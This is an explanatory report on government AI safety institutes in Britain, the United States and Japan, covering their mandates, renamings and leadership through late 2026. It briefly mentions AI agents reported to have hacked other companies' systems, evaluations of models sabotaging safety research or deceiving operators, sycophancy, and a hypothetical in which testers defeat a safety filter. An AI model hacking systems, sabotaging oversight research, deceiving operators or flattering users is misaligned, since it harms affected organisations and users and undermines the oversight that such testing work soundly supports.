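# AI Safety Institutes: what they do, how their mandates have changed, and whether a new wave is forming

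## What an AI safety institute is and where the first ones came from

An AI safety institute is a state-backed technical body that tests advanced AI models and advises its government on the risks they pose. The first two date from November 2023, when Britain launched its institute and the United States announced one. Japan opened a third in February 2024. The British institute, UK AISI, changed its name from the AI Safety Institute to the AI Security Institute in February 2025. The American one is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US Commerce Department agency that specialises in measurement. It has had three names, and its short name, CAISI, comes from the second, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation.

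These bodies mostly test frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models at or near the highest capability of their time. GO-Science (2023), the British government's science office, defined frontier AI by comparison with "today's most advanced models", so a model that counts as frontier one year may not count the next. In October 2023 the term mostly meant very large neural networks like those behind ChatGPT.

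### Why governments wanted testers of their own

In the summer of 2023, a government that wanted to know what a new AI model could do had little choice but to ask the company that had built it. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, argued in *Prime Minister's speech on AI* (2023) that the public should not rely on developers "marking their own homework", because they are competing to build the best models quickest and even they do not always understand what their models could become capable of.

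Another argument concerned weapons and espionage. Testing whether a model would help someone make a biological weapon requires knowing which pieces of help matter, and much of that knowledge is secret. *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), the UK government's founding document for UK AISI, concluded that only governments could run such tests. It added that developers' safety research followed no common standard of quality and that no one outside the companies, including governments, could verify the results.

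Sunak also claimed that only the developers were testing their models, which was nearly true. ARC Evals, a non-profit since renamed METR, had already worked with OpenAI and Anthropic to examine their systems before release. The Frontier AI Taskforce (2023), the British team that would become the institute, had reported this work seven weeks before the speech. ARC Evals tested for "autonomous replication and adaptation", roughly a model's ability to copy itself and keep going without human help. This work was valuable, but it covered one family of risks and depended on the companies' cooperation.

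The government itself had almost nobody who could do the same. When Ian Hogarth, the technology investor who chaired the taskforce, arrived in June 2023, he found one frontier AI researcher in a department of roughly 1,500 civil servants. Nearly a year later, the AI Safety Institute's *Fourth progress report* (2024) reported over 30 technical researchers.

Sunak presented building expertise before legislating as a matter of principle, asking how anyone could write sensible laws for something "we don't yet fully understand". The Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* connects the new bodies with the Collingridge dilemma: governments can steer a technology while it is young but don't yet know its effects, and by the time they do, the technology is hard to change. A testing body is an attempt to learn those effects early.

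Critics noticed at once that the proposals offered the government only knowledge. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre complained that they had no mechanism to limit harm, and that Sunak seemed content to let firms keep marking their own homework after all. The expert was right about the lack of power, but the complaint about homework is less persuasive, since a minister with competent testers no longer has to take a company's word for what a model can do, provided that the company lets the testers in.

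### From a taskforce to three institutes

The British institute grew out of the Foundation Model Taskforce, which the government announced on 24 April 2023 with a rather different purpose. Foundation models are trained on huge quantities of data and can be used for many tasks. In the UK government's *Initial £100 million for expert taskforce* (2023), ministers promised "sovereign" national capabilities, wide adoption of AI across the economy and pilot projects in public services, with safety as one aim among these. The announcement does not support the Center for AI Safety's later claim that the taskforce's purpose had always been to evaluate, discuss and mitigate AI risks.

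The remit narrowed in two steps. On 7 September Hogarth's team took the name Frontier AI Taskforce, citing the risks of frontier systems, and said its mission was to build a research team inside government that could evaluate those risks. In November the government split the original remit. The new institute took on research and evaluation, while the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology kept the work of finding public-sector uses for AI and strengthening national AI capability.

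Sunak had announced the institute on 26 October, a week before the AI Safety Summit he hosted at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The Americans used the same summit to announce theirs. ANSI's *NIST Issues Call for Participants in New AI Safety Consortium* (2023) dates their announcement to 1 November, one day before Britain formally launched what it called the world's first such institute. By most accounts, though, the idea was British. The American institute was a means of carrying out an executive order on AI that President Biden had signed the same week. In *At the Direction of President Biden* (2023), the U.S. Department of Commerce gave it work that suited a measurement agency: evaluating the most advanced models, helping develop standards for testing them and for authenticating AI-generated content, and providing environments in which researchers could study emerging risks.

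On the summit's second day, ten countries, the European Union and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, endorsed a statement on testing. China, which Sunak had invited to the summit over some objections, did not endorse it. According to the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), the participants agreed that new models should be rigorously assessed before and after deployment, and governments recognised that they had an "increasing role" in ensuring that outsiders did some of this work. The UK government's summary of the whole summit (2023) described this as an agreement on state-led testing before release.

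That description is generous, because the statement did not require any company to hand over any particular model. Axios' *Global leaders commit to pre-deployment AI safety testing* (2023) reported that nobody had settled which models the governments would test, or when. The political position did change, because ten leading developers had publicly accepted that governments had some legitimate role in testing their products.

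Japan's institute opened on 14 February 2024 inside the Information-technology Promotion Agency, a public body under the economy ministry (METI), with Akiko Murakami as director. METI's announcement, *Launch of AI Safety Institute* (2024), lists three provisional tasks: research on criteria and standards for safety evaluation, study of evaluation methods, and collaboration with the British and American institutes. The list does not include testing unreleased models, so bodies with the same title had different ambitions from the start.

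### The definition and the three functions

*Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024) treats the three institutes as similar enough to count as one kind of institution, and most later discussion follows it. It describes a first-wave institute as governmental, technical, focused on the safety of advanced AI, and without regulatory power.

AI safety institutes are part of the state, so they can draw on secret information that a university laboratory would never see. Their hires reflect their technical focus. CAISI recruited Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training language models on human feedback, and UK AISI recruited Geoffrey Irving, known for research on how people might supervise systems more capable than themselves. The institutes' focus on safety keeps them from becoming responsible for everything a government wants to do about AI, such as hospital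 software or industrial subsidies. Araujo and colleagues argue that because the institutes have no regulatory power, they avoid much procedure and political conflict, which lets a small group of specialists move quickly.

The first and last of these features are in some tension. Araujo and colleagues suggest that governmental status probably helped the institutes negotiate access to models, since a company that refuses has reason to fear tougher measures later. But an institute without regulatory power depends on ministers and legislators to impose those measures, and if they lose interest in legislating, the institute presumably loses much of its leverage.

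The definition describes three young organisations as they stood in 2024, and its authors call it a simplified snapshot. A body with legal powers or a wider remit might still be able to do the same job.

As for what the institutes do, Araujo and colleagues distinguish three functions: research, standards and cooperation. Evaluation runs through all of them. An evaluation is a systematic examination of what a model can do and how it behaves, and the UK government planned at the outset to examine four things:

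- capabilities that criminals or hostile states could misuse, for example in cyberattacks or in chemistry and biology;
- effects on society, such as bias, manipulation and damage to trust in institutions;
- the security of the systems themselves, including how easily an attacker could defeat their protections;
- abilities that might lead to a loss of human control, such as deceiving an operator.

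A single test can connect an institute's work on research, standards and cooperation. Suppose a researcher at an institute designs a set of break-in exercises on a simulated computer network and records how far a model gets. If other laboratories can repeat this research and get the same result, the exercises can become a written protocol, which is a start on a standard. Cooperation is then much easier, because two governments that use the same protocol can compare findings without first agreeing on what they mean by a dangerous model.

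An institute may help develop a standard, by working out good practice and writing it down, without having the authority to set one. CAISI published draft guidance in July 2024 on how developers should manage the risk of misuse. Japan's institute mapped the country's AI guidelines for business, point by point, to a risk management framework from NIST. Britain left setting standards to a separate AI Standards Hub under the Alan Turing Institute, the national institute for data science. Institutes cooperated by sharing test results and building scientific agreement. UK AISI tested Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet before release and shared its findings with CAISI. It also housed the secretariat for an international review, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, of the evidence on AI risk.

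The three functions partly described what the institutes intended to do. When Araujo and colleagues wrote in October 2024, only the British institute had published substantial work on concrete evaluations. CAISI had detailed plans, and Japan's institute had announced it would do no research and development of its own.

It was also unclear what should follow from a bad result. Araujo and colleagues describe evaluations as tests whose outcomes should trigger actions decided in advance. The UK government had promised much less. It said the institute would not give models a pass or fail or designate any of them as "safe", and it admitted that evaluations might miss the limits of a model's capabilities.

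### One model release, five kinds of organisation

AI safety institutes are easy to confuse with related organisations, and a hypothetical case may help distinguish them. In two months, a company plans to release a model that reasons about biology better than any before it.

The company's own safety team has been at work longest. It tests the model and builds safeguards, which are measures to stop the model from giving dangerous help. For example, the team might train the model to refuse certain requests, or install a filter that blocks answers about making a pathogen more contagious. Nobody outside the company knows the system as well, but the team works for the company that wants to sell it.

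The company may then invite a private evaluator such as METR to study a particular question, for example whether the model could carry out a long laboratory project with little supervision. The evaluator has a reputation to protect and gets no share of the sales, but it cannot require the company to cooperate and ordinarily has no access to state secrets.

The institute gets involved at about the same time. At this stage it does pre-deployment testing, which means testing a model before its developer releases it, while there is still time to fix what the testers find. The developer gives the institute access to its models under a voluntary agreement, which no law requires. CAISI signed such agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024. The institute's specialists can consult defence and intelligence colleagues about which biological knowledge is dangerous, try to get past the filter,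 and report to the company and their own government.

The committees of a standards body, such as the International Organization for Standardization, might agree over several years on how anyone should conduct and document such tests, but they never examine the model themselves. They are slow partly because they consult so widely, and one argument for the institutes is that they can bring expertise and some urgency to that process. The distinction is somewhat less clear for CAISI, because its parent agency has long written technical guidance for industry.

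A regulator can demand documents, impose a fine or keep a product off the market where the legislature has given it the power. The EU AI Office, the European Commission body that enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models, only partly fits the definition of an institute. It evaluates models and works with the institutes as a counterpart, but it is also a regulator with a much broader mandate, as Iyer (2024) emphasises in *From Safety to Innovation*.

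Suppose the institute's testers defeat the filter in an afternoon. The company's safety team can press for a delay, and the private evaluator can confirm the problem if the company asks it to. A regulator with the necessary powers could order the company to fix it. The institute can explain the weakness to the company, suggest a remedy and warn ministers, but it cannot block the model's release. The UK government said in 2023 that the institute would not be responsible for any release decision.

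## How the British institute moved from safety to security

On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, technology secretary in Britain's Labour government, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The previous Conservative government had founded it fifteen months earlier to study almost any risk from advanced AI. Kyle wanted it to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and he ruled out work on bias and freedom of speech, though he also said that its work would not change.

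### The remit before and after

At the launch, ministers described the institute's remit broadly. *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, a UK government press release of 2 November 2023, promised research into "all the risks", from social harms such as bias and misinformation to humanity losing control of AI completely.

The founding paper set out a work programme on social harms. Evaluators would look into bias, manipulation, systemic discrimination, harms to privacy and psychological effects. They would do some of this after a model's release, using incident reports and data on how people used it. The UK government also suggested that the institute might develop ways to detect bias in training data. Security was in scope from the start, alongside safety, and misuse came first among the paper's evaluation priorities.

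In Munich the government kept that first priority and added to it. *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the press release that accompanied the speech, listed chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse among the risks. A new criminal misuse team would work with the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, partly to find ways to stop abusers from using AI to make images of child sexual abuse. The Ministry of Defence's science organisation would help assess frontier models.

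The exclusion of freedom of speech is a little odd, because none of the four evaluation areas from 2023 was about it. They did include disinformation campaigns, so ministers may have wanted to reassure people who feared that a state body studying disinformation would end up policing opinions.

There was more confusion about whether the institute still worked on loss of control. The press release did not mention it, and Meyer (2025), in *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, concluded that the institute no longer seemed to be working on it. His article first appeared on 13 February, and Kyle's speech the next day shows that he was wrong. In *Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*, Kyle said that the institute's scientists wanted to understand how AI could undermine human control. He called losing control of advanced systems "catastrophic",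 especially for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that could match people at most kinds of intellectual work.

Kyle also offered less openness than the 2023 paper, which had promised to make the institute's work "available to the world", with some allowance for sensitive findings. In Munich he told the institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, and said Britain would share the results with its allies but could not discuss them publicly.

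The institute also rewrote its mission in its own documents. The AI Safety Institute had described its mission as sparing "the UK and humanity" surprises from rapid and unexpected advances in AI. The AI Security Institute now aims to "equip governments with a scientific understanding of the risks posed by advanced AI". The new mission mentions governments instead of humanity, but it is no narrower than the old one, and neither version contains the word "safety" or "security".

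Smaller edits show the change of direction better. *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, by Kore and Dhawan, lists several, taken from an earlier account by Bristow. "Societal impacts" became "societal resilience". References to AI creating "unequal outcomes" and "harming individual welfare" disappeared. The institute had named public accountability as a criterion for its evaluations, but now wrote instead of keeping the public "safe and secure". Studying impacts means asking who gets hurt, and unequal treatment is an obvious part of the answer. Resilience is about how well a society copes as a whole, so researchers can study it without comparing groups.

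### What the institute worked on afterwards

The AI Security Institute's research on loss of control grew after the name change, so the new name did not accurately describe its work. Less than four weeks after Munich, the institute's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* set out technical approaches both to misuse and to the possibility that developers lose control of highly intelligent systems.

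The institute published a research agenda in May 2025. It added criminal misuse to cyber and chemical-biological risks, as Kyle had promised, but it also included three areas that he had hardly publicised. According to the law firm Burges Salmon's *UK AI Security Institute research agenda published*, these were autonomous systems that take harmful action without meaningful human oversight, the risks that emerge as AI spreads through the economy and society, and the use of AI to manipulate or deceive people. UKAuthority's *AI Security Institute sets out research roadmap* noted a growing emphasis on two technical fields, alignment (trying to make AI systems reliably behave as their developers intend) and control (trying to restrain them even when they don't).

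By November 2026 the AI Security Institute listed seven example research areas, three of which (alignment, control and autonomy) dealt mainly with loss of control. Earlier that year it had evaluated whether models would sabotage AI safety research. That November its two directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), raised the subject with the prime minister in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*. They believed, though with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also wrote that there was "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

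The institute also continued its work on persuasion, under the heading of human influence. In 2023 the government had listed manipulation, persuasion and effects on democracy under societal impacts, so a good part of that strand continued under another name. The AI Security Institute ran large experiments on how conversational AI persuades people and published them in the journal *Science*. A New York Times report of May 2026, carried by the Indian Express, mentioned an institute study that found chatbots can swing people's political opinions. In April 2026 AI Security Institute researchers published a paper on sycophancy, the tendency of a model to tell users what they want to hear.

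Of the institute's work, societal resilience fits the word "security" least well. The AI Security Institute asked this team to monitor how people deploy frontier AI in different settings and assess the risks for the government. One of its examples is schools, where widely available AI tools are undermining learning and overwhelming teachers. This is a real problem, but a very different one from chemical weapons. In March 2026 the team published an analysis of 177,000 tools for AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with limited supervision, to learn what people were using agents to do.

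The institute's grants followed a similar pattern. Before the renaming, Meyer reports, the institute had invited applications for research on AI that manipulates public opinion, or that reinforces social biases when transport or emergency services use it. Seven weeks after Munich, the AI Security Institute announced 20 recipients of its Systemic Safety Grants. The programme kept "safety" in its name, but the announcement was titled "Strengthening AI resilience".

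| Subject | Launch remit, November 2023 | Munich announcement, February 2025 | Research, 2025–26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical, biological and cyber misuse | Included | Central | Continued |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Not named | Added, with a new team | Criminal misuse on the agenda |
| Loss of control | Included | In the speech, not in the press release | Expanded: alignment, control, autonomy |
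| Manipulation and persuasion | Included | Not mentioned | Continued as human influence |
| Wider effects on society | Included | Not mentioned | Continued as societal resilience |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Excluded | Not a listed research area |

Bias and discrimination have therefore clearly lost their place in the institute's remit, though it is less clear how much work on them the institute actually gave up. Ian Hogarth, its chair, said in the Munich press release that its focus had been on security "from the start". This is wrong about the 2023 remit but closer to the truth about the institute's practice, because it devoted its first published tests to cyber, chemical and biological capabilities, to agents and to safeguards. In 2023 the government had promised evaluations of bias, but by early 2025 the institute had apparently done little to deliver them.

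### The dispute over bias

Kyle defended the change by arguing that the institute's staff were scientists, not politicians, and so should not decide what counts as bias or discrimination. He said they also had more urgent work, since their tests had found rising capabilities relevant to national security and safeguards too weak to contain them. He also linked the change to economic growth, arguing that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so the sooner the government understood the dangers, the sooner people could benefit.

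Critics thought the government was breaking a promise. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, told Meyer that the harms of bias and discrimination were well established, and warned that a narrower approach could leave "a whole range of harms to people and society unaddressed", including some that the government had committed to tackling through the institute. Elizabeth Seger, director of digital policy at the think tank Demos, objected that the government had explicitly removed bias from the institute's scope.

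Meyer asked the government who would monitor bias instead, and had not received an answer when he published. Kyle (2025) gave one ten days after the speech, in a letter to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee. He said his department was already dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which helps develop remedies for bias and discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, which aims to ensure that the economy adopts AI safely and responsibly.

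This answers the charge that the government had stopped caring about discrimination, but it does not fully replace the institute's work on bias. The 2023 founding paper named several organisations already studying bias, including the Ada Lovelace Institute itself, and said the new institute would build on their work. The new institute could add access to the most advanced models, sometimes before release, and Kyle did not claim that either of his alternatives had that access. Funding ways to reduce discrimination in existing products is useful, but it cannot reveal problems in a model that nobody outside the developer has seen.

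Science and politics are also harder to separate than Kyle suggested. A tester can give a model a thousand pairs of job applications that differ only in the applicant's name, and record how often the model prefers one name to the other. Measuring that difference requires no political opinion, but deciding how large a difference is unfair does. The same is true of weapons risks. Scientists can measure how much a model helps a would-be poisoner, but somebody still has to decide how much help is acceptable.

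A better argument for the government's position comes from the Ada Lovelace Institute. In 2024 Birtwistle and two colleagues criticised the methods that evaluators mostly use, such as red-teaming (testing a system by trying to make it fail). They found these methods "particularly poorly suited" to assessing how AI affects minority communities, in a passage that Kore and Dhawan quote. A small team that is good at breaking safeguards may be the wrong team to study discrimination in hiring or policing. Birtwistle could fairly reply that the AI Safety Institute existed to improve such methods, and that a government which hands the problem to another body should make sure that body has access to the models.

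### Paris and the American turn

The renaming came days after the AI Action Summit in Paris, the latest in the series that had begun at Bletchley Park. Fortune (2025) noted that the summits' name had changed from "safety" in Britain to "action" in France. Kore and Dhawan complain that the organisers reduced safety to a side event.

JD Vance, the American vice-president, was blunter, telling the summit that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", as Axios' *UK renames AI Safety Institute* (2025) reported. According to Axios' *How AI safety is dying in government* (2025), the American institute's staff were not invited to the summit, and within days the Trump administration was targeting the institute in its mass dismissals of recently hired officials.

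The United States and Britain both refused to sign the summit's declaration, which called for inclusive AI and referred to international governance. Britain's refusal surprised more people. Its government cited national security and concerns about "global governance". Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* reports that it also complained that the text lacked "practical clarity". Meyer saw the refusal and the renaming as part of a British strategy of falling into lockstep with President Trump.

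The timing makes some American influence likely, but "lockstep" overstates it. In the same week that Vance mocked people worried about AI safety, Kyle warned of catastrophe if people lost control of advanced AI, and his institute went on to do more research on that risk. Dropping the work on bias and the word "safety" removed the two things most likely to irritate Washington, while the institute kept its most expensive research programmes. The new name may even have protected the existing research, although this is an inference from events and ministers have not said so.

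The British institute has kept the name Kyle chose, although the mood has changed since then. In November 2026 Andy Burnham, by then prime minister, used the directors' letter to argue for an international agreement on keeping AI under human control. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) contrasted his warning with the position of Trump, who had dismissed the need for international guardrails.

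### A remit in the hands of ministers

Kyle could make the change himself because the institute was a directorate of his department, with no separate legal existence. If an Act had set out the institute's duties, he would have needed Parliament's consent to alter them. Instead, he could write to Onwurah that he had "instructed the Institute" to test models from everywhere and had launched a new team inside it. Kyle (2025) made a formal statement to Parliament on 24 February, ten days after the audience in Munich heard of the change, and maintained that the new name better reflected the priorities the staff "have always focused on". Early that year ministers were still promising legislation to strengthen the institute's role, but the renaming did not depend on it.

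In July 2026 Burnham abolished the department. Under the UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, the institute moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister and the cabinet. Hogarth warned in Raconteur's *Does Burnham’s AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when they face random reorganisations. Four months later the institute's website still listed it as part of the abolished department.

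Ministerial control can help an institute as well as narrow its work. It allowed Sunak's government to set one up within months, and Burnham's reorganisation brought the institute closer to the person its directors would soon need to warn. A later minister could restore research on bias as easily as Kyle removed it. But members of Parliament have little say in these decisions and can struggle even to get a meeting. In July 2026 the Commons Business and Trade Committee asked to meet the institute for an inquiry into AI and the workforce. The reply took nearly two months and proposed a date when members would be away. The committee's chair told the institute's director that this was "not the way we expect public institutions to work together with Parliament" (Byrne, 2026, *Business and Trade Committee meeting*).

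## How the American institute's remit and chain of command changed

CAISI depends on executive decisions just as the British institute depends on ministers, and those decisions have come faster. Two administrations gave it three names in three years. It lost two directors between April and July 2026, and by that autumn, according to press reports, the White House wanted some of CAISI's staff to report to it. The institute's main job has changed less, because testing advanced models for national security dangers has been among its tasks since the first year.

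| Name | Founding act | Main tasks | Head |
|---|---|---|---|
| US AI Safety Institute, from November 2023 | Biden's Executive Order 14110, carried out by the Commerce Department | Research, evaluations, guidelines for testing | Elizabeth Kelly, from February 2024 |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation, from June 2025 | Statement by the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick | Contact with industry, national-security tests, assessment of foreign models, voluntary standards | In 2026: Collin Burns, Chris Fall, then Arvind Raman (acting) |
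| Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, from autumn 2026 | Apparently Trump's Executive Order 14434 | Apparently unchanged | Arvind Raman (acting) |

### The institute under Biden

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. Boak (2024), in *Biden administration names a director of the new AI Safety Institute*, says the order established the institute. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Safety Institute Renamed Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (2025) says NIST established it on Biden's directive. The second account fits later events better, since President Trump repealed the order within hours of taking office in January 2025 and the institute continued without it. In the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Trump later described what he had revoked as his predecessor's "attempt to paralyze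 this industry".

In February 2024 the administration named Elizabeth Kelly as director. She had advised Biden on economic policy at the White House and helped to draft the order. In April the commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, added five people to the leadership. FedScoop's *Commerce adds five members to AI Safety Institute leadership* lists the institute's tasks as research, evaluation and work that Biden had given NIST, such as guidance on red-teaming and on watermarking AI-generated content. A consortium of more than 200 organisations, including universities, unions and non-profits, would help.

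The institute's work already included national security. Raimondo made Paul Christiano head of AI safety, and *Gina Raimondo Unveils New US AI Safety Institute Leaders* (Cooper, 2024) reports that he was to oversee evaluations addressing national-security concerns. The chain of command was short and ordinary. Kelly's institute was part of NIST, whose director was also an under secretary in Raimondo's Commerce Department.

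### Lutnick's statement of June 2025

On 3 June 2025 Howard Lutnick, Trump's commerce secretary, announced that he would "reform" the institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. He complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security", although the institute had no regulatory power, and promised that these standards would no longer limit innovators.

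His statement is the nearest thing the second version of the institute has to a founding document. Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* and Broadband Breakfast between them give most of the tasks:

- to work with NIST's laboratories on voluntary standards for the security of AI systems;
- to make voluntary agreements with developers and private evaluators, and to lead unclassified evaluations of capabilities that could threaten national security;
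- to assess American and foreign AI systems, including how widely people use adversaries' systems and whether those systems contain backdoors (hidden ways of making them misbehave);
- to represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments.

CAISI was also to be industry's "primary point of contact" within the government and to work with the defence, energy and homeland security departments and the intelligence agencies.

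Reporters disagreed about how much had changed. Investing News Network saw a "sharp departure" from Biden's approach, while FedScoop's *Trump administration rebrands AI Safety Institute* described the institute's primary role as more or less the same. FedScoop was right about testing. The institute kept its evaluations and voluntary agreements, and Lutnick did not introduce security tests, which were already in Christiano's job description.

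A bigger change concerned whom the institute was supposed to serve. Oduro (2025), in *Shaping AI Standards to Protect America's Most Vulnerable*, contrasts its role as industry's contact point with its earlier mission of advancing the science of AI safety together with universities and civil society. Oduro, a policy manager at the research organisation Data & Society, acknowledges that the earlier arrangement did not work well. At a NIST workshop in November 2023, the first step in setting up the institute, the proposed working groups included one on society and technology. She asked that every group address civil-society concerns such as bias. NIST did not adopt this suggestion, and the society and technology group became a group on safety and security. So the American institute had begun to move away from social harms under Biden, more than a year before Peter Kyle ruled out work on bias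 in Britain.

Lutnick's last task fits awkwardly with the others. A measurement body earns trust by reporting the same result regardless of who built the model. If it must also defend American companies against foreign regulators and help secure what Lutnick called "US dominance of international AI standards", foreign governments have some reason to question its findings on Chinese models, even if its tests are careful.

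He also told the institute to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and named cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples. In 2025 the phrase was probably meant to exclude more speculative worries, above all about people losing control of AI. It became less useful for that in 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic reported that their own agents had hacked into other companies' systems.

### Mythos and the return to testing

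CAISI's written remit had always included evaluations, so the "return" to testing in spring 2026 was mainly a change in how much the White House cared about them. Trump had opposed government intervention in AI development, arguing that Biden's rules would weaken the United States in its competition with China. On 5 May the Mexican magazine Expansión, drawing on the news agency AFP, reported that his administration had changed its policy, apparently in response to Mythos, a new Anthropic model.

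Anthropic had not released Mythos to the public because the model was so good at finding security flaws in software. A model that finds many flaws can help defenders repair them or attackers use them to break in, so the outcome depends a good deal on who gets it first. Testing such a model before its release gives officials a chance to patch government systems and warn the operators of power grids and hospitals. American media reported that the National Security Agency, which handles electronic espionage and code-breaking, had obtained access to Mythos and was testing it. Chris Fall, then CAISI's director, argued that officials needed independent and rigorous measurement to understand what frontier AI meant for national security.

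This explanation is plausible, though AFP said only that it appeared to be the case, not that the administration had admitted it. It also explains why the administration changed course so easily. Cybersecurity was the first example in Lutnick's list of demonstrable risks, so Trump could support testing without conceding anything to those who had wanted an institute for AI safety. His executive order of 2 June, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, opened with an attack on "overly burdensome regulation" and then acknowledged that advanced AI brought "new national security considerations".

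### Burns, Fall and Raman

Meanwhile, the administration struggled to keep a director at the body that was to do the testing. Collin Burns became director in April 2026 and lasted only days. MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down* repeats a Washington Post report that the White House had Burns removed after realising he used to work for Anthropic.

Most people who know how to evaluate frontier models learned it at a company that builds them. The first institute had accepted this, since Christiano once ran a team at OpenAI. There is a reasonable argument for keeping a company's former employees away from a job that involves testing its products, but an official can instead stand aside from decisions about a former employer. Removing Burns altogether, so soon after his appointment, suggests either that nobody had checked his career or that somebody in the White House objected to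 Anthropic in particular. The Post's report, as MeriTalk relays it, does not make clear which.

Fall arrived about a week after the Post's story. He had run the Energy Department's Office of Science and spent three years at MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the government, before becoming an adviser to the deputy commerce secretary. He had no obvious tie to a frontier developer. He resigned in July, after three months. Bennet (2026), in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, reports an official's explanation that everyone had understood from the outset that the appointment was interim. Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, had reportedly spent some weeks looking at candidates for the permanent post. He became acting head and still held that role in early November.

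### The third name

The last renaming is harder to date than the first because it seems not to have been announced separately. On 22 September 2026, Trump told the UN General Assembly that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake". On 29 September, he signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), which The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon Renames CDAO the Super Intelligence Office* (2026) identifies as Executive Order 14434. In the order, he told agencies to replace "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law allowed.

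Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'* prints the order in full, and the text does not mention CAISI. The order is still probably the authority for the institute's new name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. NIST modified its main page on AI, now called *Super intelligence*, the day after Trump signed the order, and the press was using the institute's new name by 12 October. The name therefore most probably changed in the two weeks after 29 September.

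The institute's new name, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, changed more than the order required. Its abbreviation, CAISI, is only one letter longer than the old one, AISI, presumably so that people could keep pronouncing it the same way.

Nothing suggests that the institute's tasks changed with its name. Trump defined "Super Intelligence" as whatever existing law calls artificial intelligence, so the term covers spam filters as well as frontier models. Most people in the field use "superintelligence" to mean an intellect that surpasses the best human minds in nearly every subject, which does not yet exist. The order gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new legal definition. If Congress adopted one that covered only the most capable systems, the new term could begin to affect what agencies do.

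The Pentagon renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office the Super Intelligence Office on 13 November. Executive Gov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that existing programmes and contracts would continue as before. Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found in early December that some agencies were still writing "AI".

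### The White House Accord

On the day he signed the naming order, Trump also concluded a safety pact, known as the White House Accord, with the heads of leading technology companies. Compton (2026), in *Trump signs executive order rebranding AI as 'Super Intelligence'*, treats the two as separate acts. The order binds federal agencies, while the pact is voluntary. According to Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*, the companies agreed to work with "independent auditors", who would assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, and to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways".

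Trump called this "tremendous self-policing". The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (8 November 2026), the fullest account of CAISI's position that autumn, reported that his administration had not yet explained how it would monitor the companies. In the article, Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology non-profit, asked what role government testing still plays if the largest companies are to evaluate themselves or hire outsiders to do it.

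There is a fairly good answer to Koepke. An auditor who checks whether a model works as intended is looking for malfunctions, such as an agent that leaves its test environment and attacks another company. That is worth doing, but a model can work exactly as intended and still be dangerous. If a developer sets out to build a model that excels at finding software flaws and succeeds, the government has a serious security problem that the auditor would not report. CAISI is still responsible for finding out how serious that problem is, for which it can consult the intelligence agencies, and for assessing foreign models, whose makers have not signed the Accord.

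CAISI would also be a natural choice to check the auditors. Companies can limit what outside evaluators see or do without them, so somebody should decide what counts as an adequate audit and whether an auditor is independent. Lutnick had already told the institute to develop voluntary standards and make agreements with private evaluators. But the reported terms of the Accord do not give it this work, and without a decision from its superiors, it would have to persuade companies to accept its opinion of auditors they had chosen.

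### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it and is now the administration's "AI czar". The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who directs the government's personnel office. The Force reports directly to Trump and to his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

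Trump asked the group to coordinate the federal effort to keep America ahead in AI, as well as the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations, operators of critical infrastructure and AI companies. Its dealings with AI companies overlap with CAISI's role as industry's primary point of contact. A company that wants to discuss a risky release with the government can now approach either an acting director at NIST or a group the president listens to, and it will probably go to the group first.

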